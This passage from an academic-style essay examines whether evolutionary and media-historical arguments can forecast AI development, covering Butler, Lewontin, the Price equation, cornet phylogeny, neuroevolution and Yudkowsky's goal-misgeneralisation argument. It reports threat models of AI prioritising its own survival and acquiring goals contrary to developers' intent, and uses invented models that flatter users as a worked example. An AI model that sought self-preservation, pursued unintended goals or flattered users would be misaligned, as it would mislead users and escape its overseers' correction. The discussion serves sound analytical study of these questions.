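# Evolutionary and technological-determinist models of how AI develops

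## Evolution and media history as guides to AI

The idea that machines evolve and will end up ruling the people who build them is almost as old as the theory of evolution. Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Its central mechanism was natural selection, in which a population changes because variants with different heritable traits leave different numbers of descendants. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about self-reproducing machines, the English writer Samuel Butler obtained a copy shortly after he arrived in New Zealand, where he spent four years. In late 1862 he anonymously published a dialogue for and against the theory in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. On 13 June 1863 the same paper printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pseudonym Cellarius.

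Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life beside the vegetable and the animal. He traced their development from the lever to the engines of the Great Eastern, a giant steamship, and noted that they had developed much faster than any plant or animal. He suggested that usefulness to people had shaped machines as natural selection shapes living things. He also found "rudimentary organs" in some machines, useless parts that showed their descent from earlier ones. He thought watches had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day make clocks extinct.

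Butler then asked who would succeed humans as masters of the earth. People were creating their own successors, he wrote, by giving machines a power of self-regulation that would do for them what intellect had done for humanity. In the course of ages, man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. He expected the machines to be kind owners, since they would need people to feed, repair and build them. He first wrote that the birth of new machines would "remain always in our hands", but a few sentences later allowed that machines might acquire reproductive organs, because people had an interest in providing them. He closed by calling for the destruction of every machine, adding that if readers thought this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

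It is hard to say how seriously Butler meant this forecast. He rewrote and enlarged the article in 1865, according to his *Preface to the Revised Edition* of *Erewhon*, and he expanded the argument into several chapters of that 1872 novel. Some reviewers thought those chapters mocked Darwin. Butler denied it in the novel's *Preface to Second Edition* and described them as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", aimed at a book that he declined to name.

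The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, quote Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who warned in interviews from 2016 to 2019 that if developers program advanced systems wrongly, natural selection will favour the ones that put their own survival first. Other writers argue from the history of media and machines, citing the order in which inventions appeared or the unplanned effects of printing, the telegraph and television on society. Many of these arguments belong to technological determinism, a family of views that say technology develops by its own logic, shapes society, or both. The biological and historical forecasts both hold that competition or selection pushes development in a direction nobody chose.

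### Three claims in one forecast

Butler's forecast combines three claims that later writers have applied to AI. The first is that selection acts on the systems, so that some designs spread and others die out because of their traits. The second is that development tends towards a particular outcome from many different starting points. The third is that humans cannot change that direction.

Butler cited usefulness as evidence of selection. As evidence of direction, he cited the development from the lever to the steamship Great Eastern, and a succession of kingdoms from mineral to vegetable to animal to machine. He argued that humans were helpless because they depended on machines. Every day more people spent their lives tending machines, and returning to life without them seemed impossible.

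Selection, direction and lack of human control can each occur without the other two, as a hypothetical example about chess programs shows. In the first case, several firms sell programs, and each firm builds next year's version from whichever program sold best. Buyers want a fierce opponent one year, a patient tutor the next, and a handsome board the year after. Selection acts on the programs but gives them no consistent direction, and buyers could change what sells whenever they liked. In the second case, a single firm reissues a single program every year for faster computers, so the program looks further ahead and plays better. Development has a direction without selection, because there are no competing variants, and the firm could cap the program's strength at any time. In the third case, a free program passes from user to user until nobody can trace the copies. Copying errors change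 the colour of the board at random, and the colour doesn't affect how many people copy the program. The programs drift without selection or direction, and nobody can control how they change.

In the case of the drifting copies, development has no set direction for people to change, so the claim about human helplessness can hold only in a looser form, that people cannot control the course of development, whatever it may be. An argument that no company or government is in charge of AI supports this looser claim, but gives no reason to expect one outcome over another.

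Boudry and Friederich rely heavily on the example of dog breeding, which is a useful check on the assumption that selection always favours the same traits. Breeders decide which dogs reproduce, so selection certainly acts. But they have favoured meekness and obedience in many breeds and aggression in some fighting dogs, depending on what they wanted.

Boudry and Friederich also complain that many early forecasts of machine evolution, and some recent ones, assumed that natural selection drives life towards ever greater complexity and intelligence, which made machines look like the next step. Butler's succession of kingdoms fits that description, but his argument from dependence does not, and it barely relies on Darwin. That argument is flawed for a different reason. Butler offers only two choices, destroying every machine or admitting to slavery, but a society that cannot scrap all its steam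 engines can still decide which engines to build, who may run them and under what rules.

Some current assessments of AI reject the claim that people are helpless to steer its development. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by more than 100 experts, that the trajectory of general-purpose AI "is not fixed" and that the choices of developers, governments, institutions and communities will shape it. They also think that by 2030 progress could plateau, slow, continue at its present pace or accelerate dramatically. A determinist would reply that people can make choices without controlling the outcome. Uncertainty about the outcome does not settle that dispute, since a process can be both unpredictable and beyond anyone's control.

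### Analogy, model or instance

The evidence that an evolutionary forecast needs depends on whether its author sees evolution as an analogy for AI development, sees it as a model of that development, or thinks AI development is literally a case of evolution.

An analogy is the weakest of these. The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines it as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, however different those elements are. Butler, for example, could say that watches and lizards both came from bulkier ancestors. Such comparisons are good for suggesting questions. The eighteenth-century chemist Joseph Priestley believed that analogy had contributed to every discovery not made by accident, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* notes that this may be an overstatement. A writer drawing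 an analogy has only to show that the relations hold on both sides, but arguing from it is riskier because the accepted similarities give only some support, sometimes little, to the conclusion that a further similarity exists.

A model has to support predictions, and a list of similarities is not enough for that. Even if two things share many properties, we have no reason to expect them to share another unless further premises connect the known properties to the predicted one. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* treats this as obvious, yet forecasters often leave those premises out. For AI, the missing premises would be causal. Someone who predicts power-seeking machines from the behaviour of animals has to show what causes that behaviour in animals, that the same cause operates on AI systems, and that nothing peculiar to AI development overrides it. The model also has to get something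 right that its author did not already know.

Butler's comparison of watches and clocks is a small test of this kind. He wrote only that watches *may* one day replace clocks entirely, so it would be unfair to treat his remark as a firm prediction. Still, the analogy looked promising, since the two forms shared an ancestor, competed with each other and showed a trend towards smaller size. More than 160 years later, wall clocks are still common because people like to read the time from across a room, a preference that no one could have predicted from the history of reptiles.

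A model can be useful without being literally true of its subject. Equations for the spread of an infection, for example, can sometimes forecast the spread of a rumour. But the claim that AI development is an *instance* of natural selection is meant literally. It depends on whether AI systems vary, pass on their traits and leave more or fewer successors because of those traits, not on whether they resemble animals. These are roughly the conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out. Anyone who makes this claim has to identify the population, define what counts as a descendant, and count the descendants.

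Human planning does not in itself rule out an evolutionary account of AI. *Why we need a generalized Darwinism* argues that variation, selection and inheritance are necessary to explain any complex system of varied, replicating entities, in nature or in society, even when human intentions are involved. It also holds that these principles never suffice on their own. In *Evolutionary Social Science and Universal Darwinism*, the economist Richard Nelson distinguishes two groups of theorists. Some look for close cultural counterparts to biological mechanisms, such as "memes" as units of culture. Others hold only that cultures and species both change through variation and selection, and accept that the details may be very different.

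Knowing that a process is evolutionary may not be enough to predict its direction. Dog breeding satisfies Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection, but we can't tell from this whether the next generation of a breed will be gentler or fiercer, because that depends on which traits the breeder selects.

Anyone who uses media history to forecast how AI will develop needs to show that technologies follow a regular course at all, and that whoever described that course did not pick the cases because they fitted it. They do not need to prove that AI is a technology, because it plainly is.

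### How developers make and change AI models

Whether AI systems have anything like traits, heredity and descendants depends on how people build them. An AI model, such as GPT-5, is a computer program that turns inputs like questions into outputs like answers. An AI system combines one or more models with other software. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat window and web access.

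Most current models are neural networks, which consist of connected layers of simple processing units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a *weight*, and the weights strongly influence the model's output for a given input. In a network that processes images, the early layers may come to detect edges and the deeper layers may combine edges into faces. These features emerge in *training* rather than being written by hand. During training, an algorithm runs the model on examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its performance.

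The usual way to adjust them is *gradient descent*. Plus' *Maths in a minute* (2021), from a mathematics magazine at the University of Cambridge, explains it with a walker on a mountain in thick mist. The walker cannot see the village in the valley, but can feel which way the ground slopes, takes a step downhill, and feels again. In a neural network, the walker's position stands for the current values of all the weights and the height stands for the size of the model's error. Calculus does the work of the feet. For a single weight *w* the rule is:

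new *w* = old *w* − (step size × slope of the error at old *w*)

Suppose the error is (*w* − 3)², which is zero when the weight *w* is 3, and *w* starts at 0. The slope there is −6. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves to 0.6, then to 1.08, and so on towards 3. Large models apply the same rule to billions of weights at once. A walker might get stuck in a hollow halfway down a mountain, but Plus reports that this is much less of a danger with so many dimensions, because an apparent hollow nearly always has a way down in at least one of them. In its basic form, the procedure changes a single set of weights step by step, with no rival sets competing.

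Developers train leading models in stages. In pre-training, they expose the model to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Fine-tuning* adapts an existing model by training it further, for instance on a large collection of radiological images, and needs far less computing power. Because fine-tuning starts from the existing weights, the new model usually keeps much of what the old one could do. Developers can also pass on abilities without sharing any weights through *distillation*, in which they train a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher".

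Some companies keep their weights private and sell access over the internet. Others release *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that users can modify these models without restriction. The original developer also has no practical way to recall every copy.

An *AI agent* can plan how to achieve a goal, work through a task of many steps whose outcomes are uncertain, and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. The *Singapore Consensus* gives creating files, taking actions on the web and delegating tasks to other agents as examples. Developers build an agent by surrounding a model with software that gives it a memory, a web browser or the use of a computer. Butler could only joke about "a fertile union between two steam engines", but a model's weights are data in computer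 files, which a computer with enough storage can copy exactly.

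## What natural selection requires, and whether technologies meet it

Exact copying alone does not make anything evolve. A computer could store a million identical copies of one file, and copying them all again would only produce more identical copies.

### Lewontin's three conditions

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

1. Variation: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
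2. Differential fitness: different variants survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
3. Heredity: parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to future generations.

He wrote that a population will evolve as long as these conditions hold. In 1985 he put the heredity condition more simply, as the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith notes in his textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*: offspring must resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals.

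The list includes neither genes nor a struggle over scarce food, though people associate both with Darwin. Lewontin wrote that a population would evolve even if its inheritance were cultural. And if two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster will make up a growing share of the population, although neither takes anything from the other.

Natural selection does not require living things. Lewontin described test-tube experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues on RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. The researchers added a single RNA molecule to a mixture of its building blocks and an enzyme that copies RNA. Occasional copying errors produced mutants, some of which multiplied faster than the original under certain conditions. When the mixture contained a substance that hinders RNA synthesis, the original type took 4.1 minutes to double in number and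 a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the substance, both types doubled every minute. The mutant was fitter only when the substance was present, so any claim about its fitness depends on the environment.

Lewontin's conditions don't guarantee change. Godfrey-Smith imagines a population in which tall individuals have slightly more offspring than short ones, but the children of tall parents tend to be slightly shorter than their parents. Variation, heredity and differential fitness are all present, yet the two effects can cancel out and leave the average height unchanged. Guaranteeing change would require extra assumptions, such as exact copying and no arrivals from outside, which few real populations satisfy.

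A further problem is that Lewontin's wording covers differences in the number of offspring caused by luck, such as a lightning strike or a flood. Biologists usually call change of that kind *drift* and distinguish it from selection, often by defining fitness as the expected number of offspring. An organism with an even chance of leaving none or ten then has a fitness of five, whichever happens. Some biologists distrust such hidden probabilities and count only actual offspring.

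### More and less Darwinian populations

Bacteria, RNA molecules and pedigree dogs all meet Lewontin's conditions, but they do not all evolve in the same way. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Godfrey-Smith therefore treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. He places populations in a *Darwinian space*, whose axes measure how far each one has the features that let selection build complex adaptations. In a set of reviews that shares the book's title, Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) explain what goes wrong when a population scores low on some of these axes.

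Natural selection depends partly on how accurately traits are copied. If offspring barely resemble their parents, errors destroy improvements faster than selection can accumulate them. Animals and plants copy their DNA very accurately. Boudry and Friederich cite a typical rate of at most one mutation per ten billion DNA letters copied for organisms with complex cells. Perfect copying is also a problem, because it produces nothing new to select. Boudry and Friederich give the example of most computer viruses, which reproduce at different rates but have no source of variation.

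Another requirement is a smooth fitness landscape. Biologists picture every possible design as a point on a map, with its fitness as the height of the ground. On smooth ground, a small change makes a small difference to success, so a population can climb by many small steps. On rugged ground, the intermediate designs fail and the population gets stuck on a low peak. Code written by hand is often rugged in this sense, since deleting one bracket can stop a program from running.

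The remaining axis that matters most here is how far success depends on an individual's intrinsic traits. If success depends on luck or location, reproduction may be very unequal without favouring any design. In an extreme case, an egg cell can found a new person because of its location, while a skin cell in the same body cannot, and Dennett denies that any intrinsic superiority explains the difference. Similarly, a web browser may spread only because manufacturers install it on every new computer. Its popularity would then be poor evidence that its design was better than its rivals'.

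Populations can move within this space. The single-celled ancestors of animals competed freely with one another, whereas the cells of an animal's body mostly do not, except in cancer. Dennett calls this change *de-Darwinizing*, a term he takes from Godfrey-Smith. A population can also be Darwinian on one axis and not on another, so a forecaster who shows that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions still has to show where they lie in the space.

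### The Price equation

A population can change because some variants leave more descendants than others, or because descendants differ from their ancestors. In 1970 George Price published an equation that separates the two:

change in mean trait = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Here *z* is an ancestor's value for some measurable trait, *w* is the number of descendants it leaves, and *w̄* is the average of *w* over all ancestors. Δ*z* is the average trait value of an ancestor's descendants minus the ancestor's own.

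Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* is the *selection term*. The covariance is positive if ancestors with high trait values tend to leave more descendants, negative if they leave fewer, and zero if trait value and number of descendants are unrelated. E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄* is the *transmission term*, the average difference in trait value between ancestors and their descendants. This average gives more weight to ancestors with many descendants, because their descendants make up more of the new population.

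As an invented example, suppose that three equally common AI models flatter users in 20%, 40% and 60% of their replies, and leave 1, 2 and 3 descendants respectively. The average rate of flattery is 40% and the average number of descendants is 2. The covariance is the average of the products minus the product of the averages:

Cov(*w*, *z*) = (1×20 + 2×40 + 3×60)/3 − 2×40 = 93.3 − 80 = 13.3

Dividing by 2 gives a selection term of 6.7 percentage points. If every descendant flatters exactly as often as its ancestor did, the transmission term is zero and the average rises to 46.7%. Averaging the six descendants' rates directly (20%, 40%, 40%, 60%, 60% and 60%) gives the same answer.

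Now suppose that developers cut flattery by 10 points in every descendant. The selection term is still 6.7, because the most flattering model still leaves the most descendants, but the transmission term is −10. Average flattery therefore falls by 3.3 points to 36.7%, even though selection favours it as strongly as before. A cut of 6.7 points per generation would be enough to hold it steady, as long as the selection term stayed the same.

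That last condition matters because the equation doesn't guarantee that the selection term will stay the same. The equation is an identity that describes a change that has already happened, so anyone who wants a forecast needs other reasons to think that the next generation will change in the same direction. A positive covariance also doesn't identify its cause. The flattering models in the example might have spread because they were cheap, even if users disliked the flattery.

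*Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) shows how easily an observer can mistake one term for the other. Nettle simulated populations of 1,000 singers over 20 generations, in which each new singer learned from five members of the previous generation. In one version, singers with simple, repetitive songs attracted more learners. In another, learners picked their teachers at random but tended to simplify what they heard. In a third, singers of complicated songs had prestige and attracted more learners, but the learners forgot so many of the surprising parts that their own songs were simpler than the ones they admired.

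Songs became steadily simpler in all three versions, and the curves look almost identical. Selection caused the trend when simple songs attracted learners, played no part when learners chose at random, and worked against the trend when complicated songs had prestige. Someone who saw only the songs could not tell which role selection had played.

This confusion is less of a danger in biology. The machinery that copies DNA works the same way whatever the DNA does, and mutations are not biased towards useful traits, so the transmission term is usually close to zero. A steady trend towards a useful trait is therefore good evidence of selection. People, by contrast, alter what they pass on, often in the same direction. Nettle cites experiments in which a story or pattern passes down a chain of participants, each reproducing the previous one's version. Each participant has exactly one successor,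 so there can be no selection. Even so, regular grammar and common musical rhythms have emerged within a few steps.

Machines can also improve without selection. If cars become safer over thirty years, buyers may have stopped choosing the dangerous makes, or engineers may have put better brakes in every make. Average safety would rise either way, so that trend alone is not evidence of selection. To show selection, a researcher would have to find out whether safer cars had more successors.

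### Designers, factories and descent

Products in a market pass Lewontin's test fairly easily. Rival products differ, most new ones descend from older ones, and buyers cause some product lines to flourish and others to die out, as Boudry and Friederich point out. It is less clear how closely a population of products resembles the populations in which selection produced eyes and wings.

Inventors' purposes do not disqualify technology, since Lewontin's conditions do not require new variants to be random, but they leave less for selection to explain. Aircraft designers rely partly on trial and error and partly on aerodynamics, which lets them reject a bad wing before anyone builds it. If they then put a better wing on every new model, the gain belongs in the transmission term because selection among finished aircraft did not produce it.

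Foresight also affects where new designs come from. The biologist Hugo de Vries complained in 1906 that natural selection was "only a sieve", which could remove variants but not create them. Godfrey-Smith thinks this misses how selection helps mutation produce complex new traits by making their precursors more common. Suppose a genetic background needs one more mutation to produce an eye. While that background is rare, the right mutation will almost certainly occur in an organism without it. Once selection has made the background common, the mutation is much more likely to occur in an organism where it can complete an eye.

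The number of copies matters less in engineering. A successful product does attract more people to tinker with it, so a similar effect exists. But an engineer can also start from a single prototype in a museum, or from a patent for a machine that nobody bought. A design that failed in the market can therefore influence later machines more than one that sold well, whereas an animal that dies without offspring normally passes on no genes.

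By one standard of reproduction, a machine can have offspring when a factory measures it and builds another. This helps answer the obvious objection to machine evolution, that machines don't reproduce because factories make them. The standard comes from Godfrey-Smith's response to a thought experiment that Dennett devised for an argument about biological inheritance. Herb and Alice have their genomes sequenced. A computer mixes the two sequences as sperm and egg would, a laboratory builds the resulting DNA, and a doctor implants it in an egg that grows into a baby called Hal. No DNA molecule passes from the parents to the child, but Godfrey-Smith accepted that Hal is their offspring because structure in the parents led to similar structure in the child, though by "a somewhat tortuous causal process".

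It does matter, though, that a factory makes the copies. In his textbook chapter, Godfrey-Smith distinguishes cases in which successful variants reproduce from cases in which something more central retains them. When a rat learns by trial and error to press a lever, its brain registers the reward and produces the action again; the first press does not itself produce the later ones. A manufacturer that checks its sales figures and orders another batch is more like the rat's brain than like breeding rats. The manufacturer can also cancel the order, which is why the comparison between AI and domesticated animals will matter later.

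Engineers sometimes replace a design altogether. Boudry and Friederich expect such leaps in AI and regard them as a departure from standard Darwinian evolution, in which most steps are small. The Price equation as given above also can't include a design with no ancestors, because it compares every descendant with an ancestor. But few inventions have no ancestors at all. The first jet fighters had a new type of engine but kept the wings, tail and wheels of earlier aircraft. Whether they descended from propeller planes depends on which part one traces, since the wings may have a long ancestry and the engine a different one.

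### The family tree of the cornet

Engineers also copy from their rivals, so a machine can inherit from several unrelated ancestors at once. The best-known attempt to trace such a history concerns the cornet, a brass instrument similar to the trumpet. The palaeontologist Niles Eldredge collected cornets for decades and tried to draw their family tree as biologists do for species, by grouping them by shared features. An early version covered 36 instruments and 17 features. According to *Cornets* (2013), an article on a blog about evolutionary networks, it looked more like a bush than a tree, with bursts in which new features appeared in many lineages.

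Eldredge's explanation was that makers took ideas from one another. Around 1855 the Parisian maker Antoine Courtois moved the bell, the flared end of the instrument, from the right-hand side of the valves to the left, which made the cornet easier to hold. Other makers copied him, and some put the left-hand bell on their cheaper cornets, which still had an older kind of valve. Animals cannot copy useful traits from other species in this way.

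Horizontal transmission is the passing of traits between contemporaries instead of from parent to offspring. It makes the usual methods for building family trees less reliable, because they treat a shared feature as a sign of shared ancestry. If two cornets both have a left-hand bell, one may descend from the other, or both makers may have copied the feature from a Courtois cornet.

Ilya Tëmkin and Eldredge therefore published a network of 39 cornets in 2007, with cross-links between the branches. They ran three analyses on the same data. One built a tree from overall similarity, another looked for the trees that needed the fewest changes of features, and the third produced a network. They then drew the network's cross-links on the similarity tree and kept only those supported by at least one feature in the trees with the fewest changes. *Cornets* expresses doubt that anyone else could repeat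 this procedure, though the data are available. That is a good reason not to rely on any particular link in the diagram, but it casts little doubt on the copying itself, which is visible in the surviving instruments.

Cornets have also changed in ways that would be odd in animals. In the late 1830s François Périnet invented a valve that solved the same problem as the earlier type in a different way, rather than modifying it. The curled "shepherd's crook" cornet dominated the later nineteenth century, all but disappeared around 1900, and is now back in production. Makers can revive an abandoned design from an old catalogue, but an extinct species cannot return this way.

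Some researchers think an evolutionary account can survive moderate borrowing. *Does horizontal transmission invalidate cultural phylogenies?* reports a simulation in which languages borrowed from one another as they evolved. At realistic levels of borrowing, standard methods still recovered the shape of the family tree well. They were slightly worse at dating the splits, which they tended to place too recently. Languages may be an easier case than cornets, however. The simulation used levels of borrowing that are realistic for languages, so its results may not apply when a whole industry can take up a rival's best idea within a few years.

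Mixed ancestry does not rule out selection either. Bacteria often exchange genes and still evolve resistance to antibiotics. One can also count how many later cornet models had a single feature, such as the left-hand bell, without settling which whole cornet descended from which. The method fails when influences become too numerous to separate. Nettle quotes Godfrey-Smith's warning that if there are too many parents, there are no parents at all. Without identifiable parents, nobody can count descendants to get a value of *w* for the Price equation.

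The cornet study is mainly evidence about ancestry. Tëmkin and Eldredge's diagram shows which instruments probably influenced which others, but not how many of each were sold or how many later designs each one inspired. A cheap model may sell by the thousand without influencing any later design, so anyone arguing that cornets evolved by selection would have to choose one of these measures as fitness and then show that particular features raised it. Those features may not have been technical improvements. The shepherd's crook seems to have disappeared because the public wanted something that looked modern, not because a better instrument had arrived.

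### The case for evolutionary theories

Despite these difficulties, many theorists have found selection useful for explaining how people come to know and make things. In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell gave one of the most ambitious versions, arguing that gains in knowledge come from *blind variation and selective retention*. A process generates variants without advance information about which will work, a test selects some of them, and those are kept for the next round. Variation can be blind in Campbell's sense without being random. A person looking for a torch in a dark room may search methodically, one shelf after another, but the search is still blind because they don't know which shelf has the torch.

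This pattern also appears in accounts of immunity and of science. Niels Jerne and Macfarlane Burnet proposed in the 1950s that the body makes a great variety of antibodies at random, and that the cells whose antibodies happen to fit an invading germ then multiply. Biologists had earlier supposed that the germ itself moulded the body's defences to its shape. Later research complicated Jerne and Burnet's account but kept the basic idea. The philosopher Karl Popper described science in similar terms, as bold guesses followed by attempts to refute them.

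Godfrey-Smith thinks that theories of this kind overstate the importance of trial and error. Natural selection built human brains, but brains can now reason and plan, which is often better than trying things out. Campbell's answer was that any shortcut that lets us avoid blind search, such as eyesight or a scientific theory, is itself the product of an earlier blind search. That may well be true, but it makes the theory less useful to a forecaster. If selection has to be present only *somewhere* in an invention's past, the next version could come entirely from calculation, and we could not use the theory to predict what it will be like.

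The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter made a narrower claim in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They argued that firms follow routines, meaning settled ways of making products, hiring people, setting prices and doing research, rather than working out the best possible action at every moment. Routines persist as people come and go, which gives a firm something like heredity. Profitable firms expand while unprofitable ones shrink, so the routines of profitable firms come to govern more of the industry. Firms also look for better routines, especially when profits fall.

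Nelson and Winter openly called their theory Lamarckian, after the French naturalist Lamarck, who believed that organisms could acquire useful traits in response to need and pass them on. In the Price equation, as Nettle uses it, Lamarckian improvement comes mostly from the transmission term, whereas Darwin discovered that selection could produce apparent design even if that term were zero. Both terms can be large in Nelson and Winter's industry. Average productivity may rise through selection, as efficient firms take customers from wasteful ones, or through transmission, as all the firms buy the same new machine.

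Protecting wasteful firms from bankruptcy will slow the gain if most of it comes from efficient firms growing, but may do little harm if it comes from firms learning. The theory therefore gives economists something to measure, which a loose comparison between companies and animals does not. But Collins remarks in *The evolution of cornets* that firms, like cornets, are not a perfect match for species, because firms borrow parts of one another's business plans.

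### The objection from history

*Population Thinking and the Uniqueness of Biological Entities* explains a distinction behind Lewontin's doubts about applying his own principles to culture. In a *transformational* theory, a population changes because every member gradually changes in the same way, as when a class of children grows taller. In a *variational* theory, such as Darwin's, a population changes because the proportions of different kinds of members change, as when a class gets taller because short pupils leave and tall ones join. According to the paper, every theory of change before Darwin's was transformational.

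In *Does Culture Evolve?* (1999), the historian Joseph Fracchia and Lewontin attacked both stage theories and Darwinian theories of culture. They thought the older theories, in which societies climb through fixed stages, were arbitrary about what counts as progress. Darwinian theories divide culture into separate items and assume that individuals pick them up one at a time from other individuals. Fracchia and Lewontin argued that people instead acquire a culture by growing up inside a whole society, with its institutions and inequalities of power. They also thought the rules for cultural mutation, inheritance and selection were invented to suit each case, and they could not see what was gained by replacing history with a metaphor of evolution.

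One answer, from Gray, Greenhill and Ross in *Biological Theory*, is that "descent with modification" does not require dividing culture into gene-like units. Researchers can reconstruct how languages or tools descended from one another and test ideas about history against the result, as they do for species. Lewontin's 1970 account of selection supports their case, since he required only a correlation between parents and offspring and explicitly allowed cultural inheritance. This answers the objection about separate items, but showing that languages or tools descended from one another does not establish that selection shaped them.

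A more modest defence drops the claim about selection. Houkes (2012), in *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, discusses the philosopher Tim Lewens's suggestion that theorists of cultural evolution only apply "population thinking", which means tracking how common different beliefs or practices are without claiming that these evolve by natural selection. Houkes agrees that some recent models of cultural change do only this, but doubts that they explain much that other social scientists had not already explained. Fracchia and Lewontin suspected something similar.

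Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, keep the idea of an evolving population but replace selection with a broader process, *cultural attraction*, which is the tendency to converge on certain forms. They treat selection as a special case of it. For example, if a lecturer misspells a word on the board, students taking notes will often write it correctly because they reconstruct the word rather than copy it, so the correct spelling persists despite the lecturer's mistake. Another example is fishing hooks, whose makers test sizes and shapes on real fish but also work out in their heads what a given hook would do.

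Attraction could explain why technologies in different places end up alike even when nobody copied anybody. It helps less with Fracchia and Lewontin's point about power. If a government orders every school to buy one brand of computer, a modeller can correctly calculate that the brand has very high fitness. But the brand's success would depend on the order and hardly at all on the computer, so it would score low on Godfrey-Smith's axis for intrinsic traits. Knowing who runs the ministry would be more useful than knowing the brand's fitness for predicting what the schools will buy next year.

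## Where selection acts in the making of AI systems

Selection could act at several points in the making of an AI system, from the training of a single model to competition for users among finished products. Anyone giving an evolutionary account has to identify, at each point, what varies, what later versions inherit, what determines which versions continue, and who controls the copying.

### Inside a training run

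Gradient descent adjusts a single set of weights, so the weights in a standard training run change over time but don't compete with other sets. Each step makes small adjustments to the weights from the step before. In the Price equation, all the improvement within a run would fall in the transmission term. The developer chooses the measure of error, usually called the *loss*, and decides which versions to save and copy. A developer who trains ten models and releases the best one does select, but between training runs rather than within one.

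A process that looks much more like evolution can still end up in almost the same place. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied a simple form of *neuroevolution*, the training of neural networks by random mutation. Their procedure repeats three steps:

1. Add a small random number to every weight in the network.
2. Measure the loss again.
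3. Keep the mutated network if the loss has not risen. If it has risen, keep the mutant with probability e^(−β × rise in loss), and otherwise go back to the old weights.

The number β sets how strict the test is. Whitelam and colleagues proved that, as the mutations get smaller, the average movement of the weights approaches that of gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2, where σ is the typical size of a mutation.

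The error (*w* − 3)², used earlier to illustrate gradient descent, shows why. Suppose *w* starts at 0, mutations of 0.1 up or down are equally likely, and β is 0.1. A move up to 0.1 lowers the error, so the procedure always keeps it. A move down to −0.1 raises the error by 0.61, and the procedure keeps it about 94% of the time. Because the procedure rejects some downward moves, the average move is about 0.003 upwards. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.0005, which is βσ²/2, would also move *w* up by 0.003, since the slope is −6.

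Whitelam and colleagues also tested the result on small networks learning to reproduce a sine wave. For a network with 7,489 parameters, averaging many independent runs gave essentially the same network as gradient descent. Single runs were noisier. In a test that let some harmful mutations through, single runs looked little like gradient descent, although the average of 1,000 runs followed it. The match fails when mutations are large, and the result does not cover methods in which many networks exchange information or mutations rewire the network.

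This does not make training natural selection. The procedure needs no population, as Whitelam and colleagues point out. At each step there is one network and one challenger, and a program outside both decides which to keep, much as the rat's brain retains a rewarded action in Godfrey-Smith's example. The proof does show that random variation by itself cannot be the important difference between evolution and training, since blind mutation and following a calculated slope can lead to the same weights.

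Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, look for selection inside the network instead. They treat a large network's random starting weights as a pool of variation. Gradient descent then strengthens the patterns that reduce error and weakens the others. They add that this happens only once, because nothing creates fresh variation on top of the trained structure, and training on a new task tends to destroy what the network learned before. But a stronger connection does not leave more offspring than a weak one, so this is selection only in the sense of choosing what to keep.

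### The argument from human goals

The comparison between evolution and training matters most in an argument about what AI systems will want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a well-known version in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. Human evolution favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, including copies in relatives, a measure biologists call *inclusive genetic fitness*. People do not usually pursue it. They want food, sex, friendship and status, which tended to spread their ancestors' genes, and many now use contraception.

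Yudkowsky concludes that optimising a system for a very exact and simple objective does not make the system pursue that objective. He says this happened in "the only case we know about". An AI could likewise acquire goals that fit its training but depart from what its developers intended once circumstances change. He thinks a century of work with unlimited retries might solve the problem, but that developers will have to succeed on the first critical try.

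The human case proves that such a mismatch can happen, but one case is weak evidence of how often it will. Selective breeding provides other cases, some of them more encouraging. People bred dogs to be friendly, and many dogs seem to want human company. But nobody has bred an animal that can plan as humans do.

The researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, quotes Yudkowsky's passage to disagree with it. He thinks the usual plan of writing down the right objective and then getting the system to pursue it turns one hard problem into two extremely hard ones. If he is right, a system that doesn't pursue its training objective is a failure only if the goals it does acquire are unacceptable.

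It also matters which process in humans corresponds to training. Whitelam and colleagues mutated the weights directly, but human genes don't specify the strength of each connection in the brain. They help to build a brain that then learns from experience for decades, and that learning may be the closer counterpart of gradient descent. If so, the human example is weaker, because a child's brain receives no signal about how many descendants the child will have, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight according to the loss. The example still has some force, because people don't simply pursue the brain's reward signals either, and many refuse heroin precisely because they expect to enjoy it.

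In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope uses the distinction between evolution and learning to dispute a related argument about abilities. Some forecasters expect a *sharp left turn*, in which something inside an AI system starts gaining abilities much faster than training can add them. Their precedent is that evolution slowly produced human brains, and humans then built a civilisation in a tiny fraction of that time.

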